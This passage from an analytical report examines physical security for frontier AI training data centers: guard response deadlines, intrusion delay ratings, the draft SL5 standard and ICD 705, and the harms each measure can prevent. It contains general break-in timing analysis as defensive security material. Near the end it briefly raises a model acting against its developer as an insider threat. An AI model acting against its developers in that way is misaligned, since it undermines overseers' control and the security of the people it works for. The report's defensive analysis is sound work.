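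The method works better when an employee helps an outsider. Suppose an employee at the imaginary site switches off the outer door's sensor, but the outsider still has to force the door. If the response takes 420 seconds, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.50 with fixed times and from 0.70 to 0.55 with varying times. An owner can repeat the calculation for each sensor to find the one that a single employee could do the most damage by switching off. The result is a good argument for having two people share control of that sensor.

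The IAEA expects an evaluation to cover an insider acting alone, two insiders working together, and an insider helping outsiders. A time score can be part of that evaluation, but the evaluation also needs a separate insider analysis.

A data center's locks and cameras usually depend on computer networks, so a hacker might have the same effect as a dishonest employee. Gordon and Wyss used EASI to study this on a simple site with a fence, a portal and a vault. They assumed that an intruder who broke into a network could disable every sensor or barrier that network controlled. Hacking first was the intruder's best choice only when the network was weak and controlled important equipment. Where physical detection was poor, the intruder did better to break in without hacking. Gordon and Wyss concluded that owners should balance network and physical protection.

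The assumption of total control is pessimistic, and the assumed chances of a successful hack are arbitrary. Even so, an owner who rates a site by time should check what happens to the score if the access control network fails. A mechanical lock that still works without the network might be worth more than its few minutes of delay.

### Arriving is not the same as stopping

Engineers use a second figure, the probability of neutralization, for the chance that the guards stop the intruders once they arrive. The IAEA counts it as a success if the intruders give up. Multiplying the two gives the effectiveness of the whole system:

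effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

If the guards at the imaginary site have a 0.70 chance of arriving in time and a 0.8 chance of then stopping the intruder, the site's effectiveness is 0.56. One unarmed guard might stop a lone burglar but not an organized group, so a site with a fast response can have a high interruption score and still be poorly protected.

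Bennett and Sasser assume that the response force can at least hold up the intruders until more help arrives. The analyst has to work out separately how many people that takes. Neutralization is much harder to estimate than arrival. Estimating it at nuclear sites can involve simulated combat, and Rivera and colleagues report considerable debate about whether those simulations are valid.

A data center standard could leave out combat models and still require more than an arrival time. It could define the attacker, as LPS 1175 does for doors, and require the owner to show that the responders have the numbers, training and legal powers to deal with that attacker. An owner who relied on a single patrol guard would then have to count the time until the police arrived, unless the guard could delay the intruders.

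### What a standard could require

Rivera and colleagues think path-search software ranks routes of similar length reasonably well, but they advise significant skepticism about the scores themselves until someone analyzes the worst routes in detail. This is a serious objection to printing a score such as 0.83 on a certificate. Customers would compare it with another site's 0.86, even though the difference could easily come from different analysts, test data or assumptions about the guards.

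This objection is weaker against requiring the analysis. A standard could require every owner to list the routes to the most valuable rooms, state the delay on each route after the first reliable alarm, and show that responders would arrive within that time on the weakest route, with a stated margin. The auditor would check the diagram, the door certificates and the drill records, and the site's certificate would record only whether it had passed.

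The margin has to reflect how much the guards' response time varies. At the imaginary site, with 30 percent variation, an average response of 300 seconds gives a score of 0.93, and an average of 420 seconds gives 0.70. An alarm at the outer door leaves 480 seconds, so an owner who compared only averages would accept either. Setting the margin therefore takes repeated drills at the site.

A time analysis costs more than counting cameras, and its inputs are open to argument, as supporters of feature lists can fairly object. But the uncertainty about delays and guards exists at every site, including those with a Rated-4 certificate. A time analysis requires the owner to write the assumptions down, so an auditor who doubts the 240 seconds at the racks can ask where the number came from.

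## The case for fixed response deadlines: the draft SL5 standard

An owner and an auditor could argue for weeks about the 240 seconds at the racks. A standard could avoid much of that argument by setting one deadline for every site, such as five minutes for guards to reach an alarm. The auditor could then check compliance just by timing a drill. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group writing a security standard for AI developers, includes such deadlines in its first draft. The name SL5 comes from a scale that RAND published two years earlier.

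### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could expect to stop. Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures RAND estimates are needed, including all those from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the benchmark asks of the building |
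|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights kept mainly in cloud providers' guarded data centers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas, frequent sweeps for intruders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval |
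| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times, nobody left alone with the system, frequent inspection of devices |

None of the benchmarks specifies how long a door must hold or how soon guards must arrive. The times in the physical measures are suggested intervals between checks, such as an hour between sweeps for intruders at SL3 and a week between device inspections at SL5. Sweeps can find someone hiding in the building, but they are a poor substitute for an alarm because an hourly sweep would coincide with the eleven-minute break-in described earlier less than one time in five.

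RAND's scale does include a deadline indirectly. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. For some of the details, it refers readers to the government's building specifications, which include response times.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so someone still had to turn SL5 into requirements a builder could follow.

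### Why the draft starts with buildings

The task force began work in March 2025. A year later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they label a preliminary draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI developers, data center operators and chip suppliers among the participants. The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although Thiergart and colleagues note that the people named don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

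The attackers in the draft SL5 standard have resources comparable to those of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Nobody can build a secure hall or redesign a chip in six months, so version 0.1 covers only work that developers must start years ahead.

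Experience with secure government rooms supports this order of work. Cushman & Wakefield, a real-estate company, estimates in its article *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* that planning, building and approving such a room takes 12 to 24 months or longer. The company has a commercial interest in urging readers not to wait, because it sells them services, but a hall full of AI chips is unlikely to be quicker to build than a secure office.

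A guard deadline belongs in a draft about slow-moving items because the site plan determines the distance from the guard post to the farthest hall. An owner can hire guards fairly quickly, but one who discovers after construction that the walk takes seven minutes may have to build another guard post and staff it around the clock.

In their overlay on NIST SP 800-53, Thiergart and colleagues add requirements to three physical controls, covering unescorted access, mantraps and electronic emissions, but they do not fill in the blanks in PE-6(2). The deadlines are in a separate section on construction, which covers requirements with no direct equivalent in the NIST catalogue, so an assessor who worked only through the numbered controls would miss the deadlines.

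### Inside a Red Zone

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is any area where a computer has network access to the protected models and secrets, and a Black Zone is any area with no network path to them. A frontier training cluster would be in a Red Zone, as would a remote office whose staff log in to the protected network.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an enclosure without gaps. The draft prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, and openings for air ducts, power and fire sprinklers must not weaken the boundary. Shielding blocks radio signals emitted by the equipment inside, because a spy might reconstruct data from them. Every entrance and exit has a mantrap that requires more than one identity check and uses sensors to detect a second person slipping through.

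Only people with the highest of the developer's five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The two-person rule addresses the threat of an employee acting alone, which a time-based score cannot measure. Alarm sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the space inside.

Around the Red Zone, Thiergart and colleagues require "Security in Depth", meaning outer layers such as fences and controlled areas that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach it. These requirements mostly specify features. The construction section doesn't state how many minutes the enclosure or the mantrap doors must withstand forced entry.

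### Five minutes or fifteen

The draft takes its deadlines from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle sensitive intelligence. The detailed rules are in a standard and a longer set of specifications published under the directive.

The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) distinguishes closed storage, where everything secret goes into a government-approved security container, from open storage, where staff can leave it out in the room. Open storage needs a quicker response because an intruder who gets into the room doesn't also have to open a container.

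Thiergart and colleagues summarize the rule as five minutes for open storage and 15 for closed. They leave out a condition in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (version 1.5, 2020).

| Type of room in the United States | SL5 draft, version 0.1 | Government specifications, version 1.5 |
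|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without Security in Depth | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Open storage with Security in Depth | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |

A hall that runs a model day and night fits the definition of open storage much better than that of closed storage. The weights are spread across the memory of many chips, and staff can't lock a working cluster in a security container at the end of a shift. The draft calls for shielded rack enclosures around the systems that process the weights, but only to contain stray signals, and it doesn't treat them as approved containers. It also calls for chips to keep data encrypted except during computation, so a developer might argue that encryption serves the same purpose as a container. The draft doesn't settle whether this would count. Closed storage could apply more easily to the encrypted drives that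 the draft prescribes for large transfers between sites, because staff can put those in a safe.

Read literally, the draft gives the guards of a training hall five minutes to respond. But it also requires Security in Depth at every site, which is the condition for allowing 15 minutes under ICD 705, the government rule. One owner could reasonably claim that the draft adopts that exception along with the rest of ICD 705, while another could follow the draft's own summary and plan for five minutes. The next version would have to specify which deadline applies, because the difference affects where the guards are stationed and how many the site needs.

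The 2010 standard also has a "continuous operation" category for rooms that are both running and staffed 24 hours a day. A training hall runs all night but may have nobody in it. The draft's requirement for two people "at all times" could mean that two people must always be in the hall, or only that nobody may be there alone. If it means constant staffing, the hall would fall into the continuous operation category. Version 1.5's section on response times within the United States lists no figure for that category, but the specifications set a five-minute response time overseas.

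In the government system, an accrediting official approves the room and decides whether its outer layers justify the slower response. The draft gives this role to the developer's chief security officer or site security manager. In the 2010 standard, the site security manager carries out the requirements and reports to the accrediting official, so the draft would allow one employee to do both jobs. That employee could approve the longer deadline and save the company the cost of extra guards.

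### Is five minutes soon enough?

Whether guards interrupt a break-in depends on how long they take to respond and how much time the intruder still needs after the alarm. A deadline fixes only the response time. At the imaginary site used earlier to calculate a probability of interruption, the intruder passes a fence, an outer door and a hall door, then works at the racks for four minutes. The table applies both deadlines to that site, assuming the guards arrive exactly at the deadline.

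| Where the first alarm comes | Time the intruder still needs | Guards take 5 minutes | Guards take 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fence, as the intruder starts on it | 9 minutes | 4 minutes before the end | 6 minutes too late |
| At the outer door, as the intruder starts on it | 8 minutes | 3 minutes before the end | 7 minutes too late |
| At the hall door, as the intruder starts on it | 6 minutes | 1 minute before the end | 9 minutes too late |
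| Inside the hall, once the door is open | 4 minutes | 1 minute too late | 11 minutes too late |

The five-minute deadline is short enough here unless the first alarm comes from inside the hall, and the 15-minute deadline is always too long. Both would be short enough at a site with 20 minutes of delay after the first alarm, but too long at a site where the intruder needs only three minutes after it. The site could comply with the deadline in all these cases, so a certificate of compliance would not show whether the guards could interrupt a theft.

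A deadline has a clear advantage over the average response times used in the calculations because it forbids the slow responses that account for much of the risk. With an average response of five minutes and the usual 30 percent variation, the imaginary site has a 0.93 chance of interrupting the intruder. If the guards always take exactly five minutes, the chance rises to about 0.98. The auditor would need to time enough drills to be confident that the guards meet the deadline even on a bad night.

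The exception for Security in Depth is sensible in principle, because guards can take longer and still arrive in time if outer layers reveal the intruder earlier. But version 1.5 accepts any one of several arrangements, including a fenced compound with a controlled gate, and doesn't require anyone to measure how much warning the arrangement provides. A fence without a sensor provides warning only if someone notices the intruder. In the United States, Security in Depth also permits a lighter wall around open storage, so a room can have both less delay at its boundary and a slower response.

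The same government specifications contain a delay time that Thiergart and colleagues did not adopt. For most overseas secure rooms not under an ambassador's authority, version 1.5 requires a boundary that resists forced entry for five minutes. Outside the highest-threat locations, an open-storage room must have both this boundary and a five-minute alarm response.

That pairing is closer to what a training hall needs. If the alarm goes off when the attack on the boundary begins, guards who meet the deadline arrive as the intruder gets through. The time the intruder still needs inside the room is then the safety margin. If the only working sensor is a motion detector inside, the boundary's five minutes have passed before the guards are alerted. For closed storage overseas, the specifications combine the five-minute boundary with a 15-minute response, which leaves ten minutes for the safe and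 any other obstacles to cover, but a hall of running chips has no safe.

The draft could require a minimum delay after the first alarm as well as a response deadline. The main objection to a fixed delay for every site was that guards might be two minutes away from one site and 20 from another. A binding five-minute deadline removes most of that variation. If the draft also required eight minutes of delay after the first alarm, owners would have a three-minute margin without building a full model of their site. Eight minutes is only an illustration, and the right figure would depend on how long an intruder needs at the racks.

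The draft's section on alarms also doesn't specify who has to arrive. One guard with a radio could meet a five-minute deadline and still be unable to stop the attackers the draft is meant to protect against. RAND's SL5 benchmark specifies several armed guards but sets no deadline for them to reach the room.

### Why borrow the government's rules?

A standard can use ICD 705 immediately. US agencies have applied the directive since 2010, and contractors already know how to build rooms that meet it. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes it as publicly available, so developers can read its requirements without buying the text. The 2010 standard also requires a certificate for the installation and maintenance of a contractor's alarm system, so there are firms that inspect these systems. A new committee would need time to agree on equivalent rules,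 and the task force wants sites ready by 2028 or 2029.

Fixed rules also make sites comparable. Agencies must accept one another's accredited rooms as long as no waiver applies, which would be hard if each agency set its own response time. RAND also argues for concrete security measures, because organizations using flexible frameworks can reach very different conclusions about what robust security requires. RAND considers this reasonable when a company is mainly risking its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm the public. The theft of a frontier model's weights could harm the public, which weakens the case for letting each developer decide how quickly its guards must respond.

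A developer that adopts ICD 705 gets requirements for shielding against stray electronic signals as well as deadlines for responding to alarms. The Foundation for American Innovation found that ordinary data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against these signals outside classified settings.

These advantages depend partly on who does the accrediting. Agencies can trust one another's rooms because an accrediting official has approved them. If each developer accredits itself, a customer has less reason to trust the result, even if every developer uses the same numbers.

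ICD 705 also discourages owners from exceeding its minimum requirements, because doing so requires a waiver even when the risk justifies it. FedRAMP had noticed that cloud providers tend to treat a minimum as a maximum, and ICD 705 comes close to making it one formally. The waiver rule helps keep secure rooms uniform across agencies, but it would be odd for a training site whose owner wanted guards to arrive within three minutes. Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether they intend to keep it.

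### Which parts of ICD 705, and which version

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much of ICD 705 a data center needs. They call for "an applicable subset" that depends on what the developer most wants to prevent. A developer concerned only with the theft of weights and encryption keys might need fewer measures than one that also fears sabotage, stolen research ideas or an AI system acting against its owner.

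Soundproofing shows why the choice matters. Government secure rooms need walls that keep conversations private, and the draft calls for similar walls around Red Zones. An office where researchers discuss a new training method could benefit from them much more than a machine hall where nobody holds meetings. For the machine hall, the owner might do better to spend the money on stronger doors.

The storage category also affects the walls. Under version 1.5, a closed-storage room in the United States has no forced-entry requirement if nobody discusses secrets there. If a developer persuaded its own security officer that encrypted racks counted as closed storage, it could have ten more minutes to respond and no longer need walls that resist forced entry. Those looser rules would make sense for papers in a heavy safe, but they would be a serious weakness in a hall full of running chips.

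Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may require an updated ICD 705, along with separate overlays for AI data centers and secure AI offices. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), also focuses on AI sites, examining threats and security gaps in purpose-built AI infrastructure. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

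The rules that the draft borrows are also changing. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence ordered every secure room in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association. On May 4, 2026, officials withdrew the compliance-plan requirement on which many contractors had based their 2028 schedules. Cushman & Wakefield reports that version 1.5.1 of the specifications remains in force and that a revision is coming.

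The memo introducing version 1.5.1 (National Counterintelligence and Security Center, 2021) describes changes to Chapter 13, which contains forms and plans, so the response times in Chapter 3 probably still stand. The coming revision could change them. A final SL5 standard should therefore state its own deadlines and their conditions, or name the edition it relies on. Otherwise a developer could plan a guard post around a five-minute response and find that a different deadline applies when the building opens.

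### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes another approach to SL5. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The design divides the computers into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. The aim is to leave an attacker as few ways as possible to get the weights out, so that security depends less on how fast the guards respond.

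In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It now says developers can build these inference sites with proven technology, but only by accepting limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The restrictions would suit a frontier training cluster poorly because its developers need to change software and save new checkpoints as they work. A developer could move finished models to such a site, but the weights would first be in the training hall for months.

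## Whether delay protects what a training cluster holds

A door rated to resist forced entry for an hour would not slow a thief who copies model weights over a network. A delay rating is therefore worth requiring only if a developer fears losses from break-ins that guards could prevent by arriving in time.

### The case for spending elsewhere

IAPS based its report on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. IAPS calls for urgent work on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use or radio signals, and on supply chain attacks, in which someone alters hardware before it is installed. It also stresses exfiltration, in which an attacker who already has access transfers weights out of the site. Stronger doors do little against most of these attacks, because altered equipment arrives as an ordinary delivery and an attacker on the network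 may be in another country. According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or even years, far longer than the few minutes a door might delay an intruder.

But IAPS was looking for neglected problems, so it gave priority to attacks that are unique to AI hardware, require a state's resources and fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. Doors and guards are familiar, and one operator can be responsible for all of them, so IAPS would probably have left them off its list even if they were weak at every site. The report is good evidence that the three kinds of attack need attention, but the absence of break-ins from the list is poor evidence that they can be ignored.

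The Foundation for American Innovation examined where the assumptions behind widely used security standards fail in one simplified case, a data center with a single owner and tenant that trains frontier models. Most of the gaps it found are inside the computer system. Traffic between the chips is too heavy for the usual inspection tools, and an attacker who takes over the network that manages the machines can spread across the whole cluster. The standards also give too little attention to firmware (the basic software built into hardware) and to checkpoints.

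The Foundation considers physical security more important when the attacker is a state, but the specific weakness it identifies is poor control of stray signals. Its near-term recommendations concern overlays, checkpoint storage, management networks and plans for handling incidents. Comparing documents can reveal a missing rule, but not how often attackers would exploit the gap.

Other work on AI data centers has similar priorities. Lava Labs' list of ten risks, as SecurityWeek describes it, starts with firmware and hardware and puts facility management systems sixth. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling controls, but only because a separate effort will cover them. NIST has also listed facility construction and physical security among the topics for a workshop on AI data centers.

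The main opposing evidence is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists and visits to large cloud companies' data centers with former special forces operators. Harris and Harris concluded that gaps in cyber and physical security would let a competent adversary easily obtain sensitive material. One of them told TIME (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*) that dozens of sites could prove impossible to upgrade to the necessary level. The report is partly redacted and relies heavily on unnamed insiders, so outsiders can't easily check how serious the physical gaps were.

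Harris and Harris report that lab insiders described state actors regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both could be true, since spies and the companies they steal from have little reason to publicize a theft. But without a documented case, nobody can say whether a thief would be more likely to break in over the network or physically enter the data center.

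### When each harm is complete

An intruder inside a training site could do several kinds of damage that take different amounts of time, so guards who arrive too late to prevent one kind may still prevent another.

| Harm | When it is complete | Does stopping the intruder afterward help? | Effect of encryption or limits on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging power or cooling | When the equipment fails | It prevents further damage | None |
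| Destroying computers | Machine by machine | It saves the remaining machines | None |
| Removing computers | When they leave the site | Only if someone recovers them | Encryption protects the stored data but not the hardware |
| Tampering with hardware | When the altered part is in place, though its effects may come later | Yes, if the owner then finds the part | Limited, because the part may handle decrypted data |
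| Copying weights | When a usable copy is beyond the owner's reach | No | Large |

At the imaginary site used earlier to calculate the probability of interruption, an intruder is across the yard one minute after starting on the fence, through the hall door after five minutes and finished at the racks after nine. Suppose that the fence sensor works, the guards arrive exactly five minutes after the alarm, some cooling equipment stands at the far side of the yard, and an intruder needs another 90 seconds to leave by the same route.

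| Target | Event the guards need to prevent | Time after the alarm | When the guards arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment in the yard | The first damage | 1 minute | 4 minutes too late |
| Computers, to destroy them | The first damage | 5 minutes | Just as it starts |
| Weights, to copy them | A finished copy | 9 minutes | 4 minutes before |
| Computers, to steal them | Departure from the site | 10.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes before |

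The fence, the doors and the guards' performance are the same in all four cases. A certificate stating that the guards arrive "in time" would have to specify which harm they can prevent by then.

#### Power, cooling and machines

Equipment in the yard is hard to protect with delay because an intruder can reach it without passing through most of the doors, so a stronger hall door would not help. An owner could build a resistant enclosure around the equipment. Or the owner could keep spares and a second supply elsewhere on the site, which would limit the harm without relying on guards.

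Checkpoints limit the work lost in a short outage. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at the scale of an AI data center fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks, so developers already need software that works around faults. That software also helps after an attack that destroys a few machines, but not if the site has no electricity. According to TIME, the Harris brothers warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable a leading site for months. An attacker might also reach the power and cooling controls through a network, which a delay rating would not cover.

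An intruder can do more damage with each minute inside the hall. Thieves who want to sell the machines need more time than intruders who only want to damage them, because they have to get the machines out, so delay works best against theft. Guards can also stop thieves on their way out, which lets the owner recover the equipment.

#### Altered hardware

An intruder could fit an altered part that leaks data or disrupts training long after they leave. Guards who arrive after the intruder has left can still be useful, provided the alarm leads the owner to take the affected machines out of service and inspect them. Against this harm, knowing that somebody entered the hall and which racks they reached may help more than delaying them at the door for another two minutes.

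An intruder who wants the part to stay hidden also has a strong reason not to break anything, because a forced door would prompt the owner to start looking. This fits the NPSA's advice to put detection ahead of delay when an owner expects a covert attack. A forced-entry rating therefore offers limited protection against spies, although a strong door may be part of the reason they choose a quieter way in. Parts altered at a factory or in a warehouse come in with the owner's permission, so the door would not delay them and the alarm would not go off.

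#### Copied weights

Encryption can prevent someone who steals a drive without the keys from getting a usable copy of the model, though the thief could still sell the hardware.

The chips must use decrypted weights during training, however, so encrypted storage shifts the risk toward the running machines and the systems that hold the keys. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware that would enforce protection of the weights and leave attackers far fewer ways to reach them. It also calls defending weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. An owner who already had such hardware could reasonably accept less delay at the hall door, at least against theft, but few should plan a building assuming it will arrive in time.

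Limits on outgoing data work differently. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security AI data centers can restrict the rate at which data enters and leaves. Such limits are useful because weight files are so large, which is partly why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". The table shows how long an illustrative two-terabyte set of weights would take to leave at different speeds.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send two terabytes |
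|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

A strict limit therefore gives the network a longer delay than any door could provide. At the lowest speed, security staff could take a day to investigate a suspicious transfer and still stop it. But on a network, as at a fence, delay helps only after the intrusion is detected. Hackers who stayed hidden for months could finish the transfer at any of these speeds. The limit would also hinder the developer's own work, since finished models have to leave the site. If they leave on encrypted drives, as the draft SL5 standard prescribes, someone has to guard the drives.

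Limits on the network do not stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building. As the weights become harder to steal remotely, a determined thief has more reason to go to the site. The case for working on networks first is strong, but success there would make physical delay more valuable.

Size protects algorithmic secrets much less than it protects weights. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who worked on the draft SL5 standard, points out that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code. She considers these secrets harder to secure than weights and says stealing them could help an attacker plan better-informed sabotage. A limit on outgoing data hardly affects something that small, and an intruder who reached an unlocked computer might need only a moment. Delay would have to keep the intruder out of the room, since there would be almost no time to interrupt the theft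 once they were inside.

### People who are already inside

A delay rating applies to attackers who have to break through a locked door. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes insiders who could instead use their authorized access to damage network equipment, steal intellectual property or sabotage software.

Google said in May 2024 that its data centers have six layers of physical controls, but that its threat models also include attackers who already have legitimate access to the data center floor. It therefore treats the machines as needing protection of their own, even behind those layers.

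Shah and Feldman (2026), writing for Lawfare, warn that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same commercial data centers, so a hostile tenant could walk in and plant a device near a neighbor's machines. The outer walls and front gate do not delay such a tenant, but the boundary around each customer's space still does if it is a real wall with its own alarm. This is a reason to rate inner boundaries separately, though a frontier training cluster in its own building would need this less.

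Thiergart also wants developers to treat the AI systems inside a data center as a new type of insider threat. A model that acted against its developer would already be running on the machines, so a delay rating would matter only if the model needed a human accomplice to enter the building.

### What has happened at data centers

Data Center Knowledge compares the five reported cases of sabotage or theft from 2006 to 2016, mentioned earlier, with more than 70 significant breaches by cyberattack in the first half of 2023. Cyberattacks are much more common. The counts cover different periods, and companies may report the two kinds of incident differently, but those differences can't explain the whole gap. Most cyberattacks have nothing to do with frontier models, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about how someone would steal one.

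*Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021) reports that in 27 years of collecting incident reports, the Uptime Institute had not recorded a single outage caused by sabotage. The paper regards this as a sign of success, but it could also mean that few people had tried. The figure covers outages, so it would not include data theft that left the computers running. The paper also acknowledges that unauthorized acts could have caused some of the many incidents recorded as human error.

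A delay rating is meant for attacks like the London burglary described earlier, provided the rating covers the roof as well as the doors.

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. WiredGov's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026) attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike. WiredGov describes significant disruption to financial, business and consumer services, while Bisnow considers the economic disruption minor.

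The useful response came after the strikes, when, DefenseScoop reported, Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. The developer of a frontier model would find that harder, because few other sites have enough linked chips to continue the training run. The developer could at least keep checkpoints at another site so that an attack on one building didn't erase months of work, but thieves could then steal the model from any site that held a copy.

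A smaller attack became public in November 2026 through an Arizona grand jury case. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old of planting an explosive at an electricity substation in Mesa that serves a nearby data center. The suspect was injured, and the damage came to almost $148,000. An indictment doesn't establish guilt, and the data center may not have been the target. If it was, the attacker chose equipment outside the data center's fence, where a delay rating for the computer hall would not have applied.

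Such events have made owners nervous. A supplier told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security services, and the FBI has increased its contact with data center operators. But nobody appears to have published what an engineer would need from a real break-in: the time of the first alarm, how long each barrier held and when the guards arrived. Without those times, no one can work out whether five more minutes of delay would have changed the result.

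These cases are an even weaker guide to break-ins by foreign intelligence services. A list of reported burglaries will not include an agent who enters unnoticed, copies something and leaves, and it may not include one who is caught if the government keeps the case secret. The drone strikes show that at least one state is willing to attack commercial data centers, but not that it would send people inside one. It is therefore unclear how often states attempt such break-ins, and the lack of public cases is no reason to assume they don't.

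### What a delay rating would cover

A delay rating would help most against outsiders who force their way in and then need time, because guards can still prevent some of the loss when they arrive. Thieves taking computers or drives are the clearest example, followed by people trying to copy weights at the racks or destroy a large part of the hall.

A delay rating would help less with harms that are complete within a minute or so of entry, such as damage to exposed cooling equipment or the theft of a short piece of code. The rating would have to show that guards could reach the intruder before the last barrier gave way, which would require much more delay or much closer guards. A standard could let owners use other remedies for these cases, such as spare equipment or stricter separation of the most sensitive offices.

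The rating would not cover copying over a network, altered deliveries, authorized staff, drones or side-channel attacks from beyond the walls. A developer with a badly defended network would probably reduce the risk of losing its weights more by fixing the network than by buying better doors, and whoever certifies the doors should not suggest otherwise.

For the harms it does protect against, delay matters more when police are far away, because the owner then needs either more delay or a larger guard force of its own. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies are building new AI data centers, especially for training, in more remote areas to be closer to power plants. Lee lists physical access as one of six layers of security, with hardware, networks, models, software and geopolitics.

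A developer may need to decide about walls first even if it considers network theft the greater danger. Engineers can tighten a limit on outgoing data after a cluster opens, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that securing facilities would take years. Although IAPS emphasizes other threats, it also advises owners to include security features from the start because adding them later costs more.

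## Whether a timed rating could be measured and certified at a training site

The US military already designs buildings by comparing how long they delay an intruder with how long guards take to arrive. Its criteria are in the Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2020), which is free to download. They replaced *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, the handbook with the rule of thumb that delay should equal response time, and are stricter at the higher levels of protection.

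### The military's worksheet

Planners begin with an asset, such as secret documents or weapons, rather than with the building. They assign the asset a threat severity level, which defines the attackers and their tools, and a level of protection, which determines the delay. The last column of the table shows the comparison for a hypothetical site whose guards take three to seven minutes to respond.

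| Level of protection | General goal for delay | Delay compared with response | Delay needed at the hypothetical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | At least 1 minute | More than the shortest response | More than 3 minutes |
| Medium | At least 5 minutes | More than the shortest response | More than 3 minutes |
| High | At least 15 minutes | More than the longest response | More than 7 minutes |
| Very high | At least 30 minutes | 25 percent more than the longest response | 8 minutes 45 seconds |

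Planners may adjust the general goals if they are confident about the response times. At the low and medium levels, the delay only has to exceed the guards' fastest response time, so the guards could often arrive too late. A frontier training cluster would need the comparison of delay and response time used for the high or very high level.

For each layer of protection, a designer lists the walls, roof, floor, doors, windows and utility openings, and looks up how long each would resist the expected attackers. The layer's rating is the time for its weakest element. The designer then adds up the ratings from the innermost layer outward until the total reaches the required delay, and puts the sensors at the layer where it does. This places them close to the critical detection point.

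The worksheet adds up only the delays from barriers. At the hypothetical site from the earlier calculations, the fence and two doors account for 230 of the 540 seconds the intruder needs. Most of the rest is the four minutes spent at the racks, which the worksheet has no box for. It has a box for escape time, which suits assets that someone carries away, but a version for model weights would also need one for copying time.

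The delay figures come from tests and estimates based on them. If the tables have no figure for the expected attackers, the Department of Defense tells designers to use the figure for the next lower threat level. That figure could overstate how long a wall would delay the expected attackers, so certifiers should not use it.

The Department of Defense's companion criteria for alarms, *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), require each sensor to detect at least 95 percent of intrusion attempts in its area. For most systems, they allow a lag of three to ten seconds before the alarm reaches the monitoring station. A data center standard could adopt both figures unchanged.

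### What makes a campus hard to rate

Military designers often work with a single room or building. A training campus can have several large halls, and its perimeter alone can produce frequent alarms. The Department of Defense suggests perimeter zones of about 100 meters. It allows each outdoor perimeter sensor up to three alarms a day from harmless causes, such as animals, and one with no known cause. A square campus one kilometer on a side would have 40 zones. With one sensor in each, it could have 160 such alarms a day, or one every nine minutes on average, and still meet the criteria.

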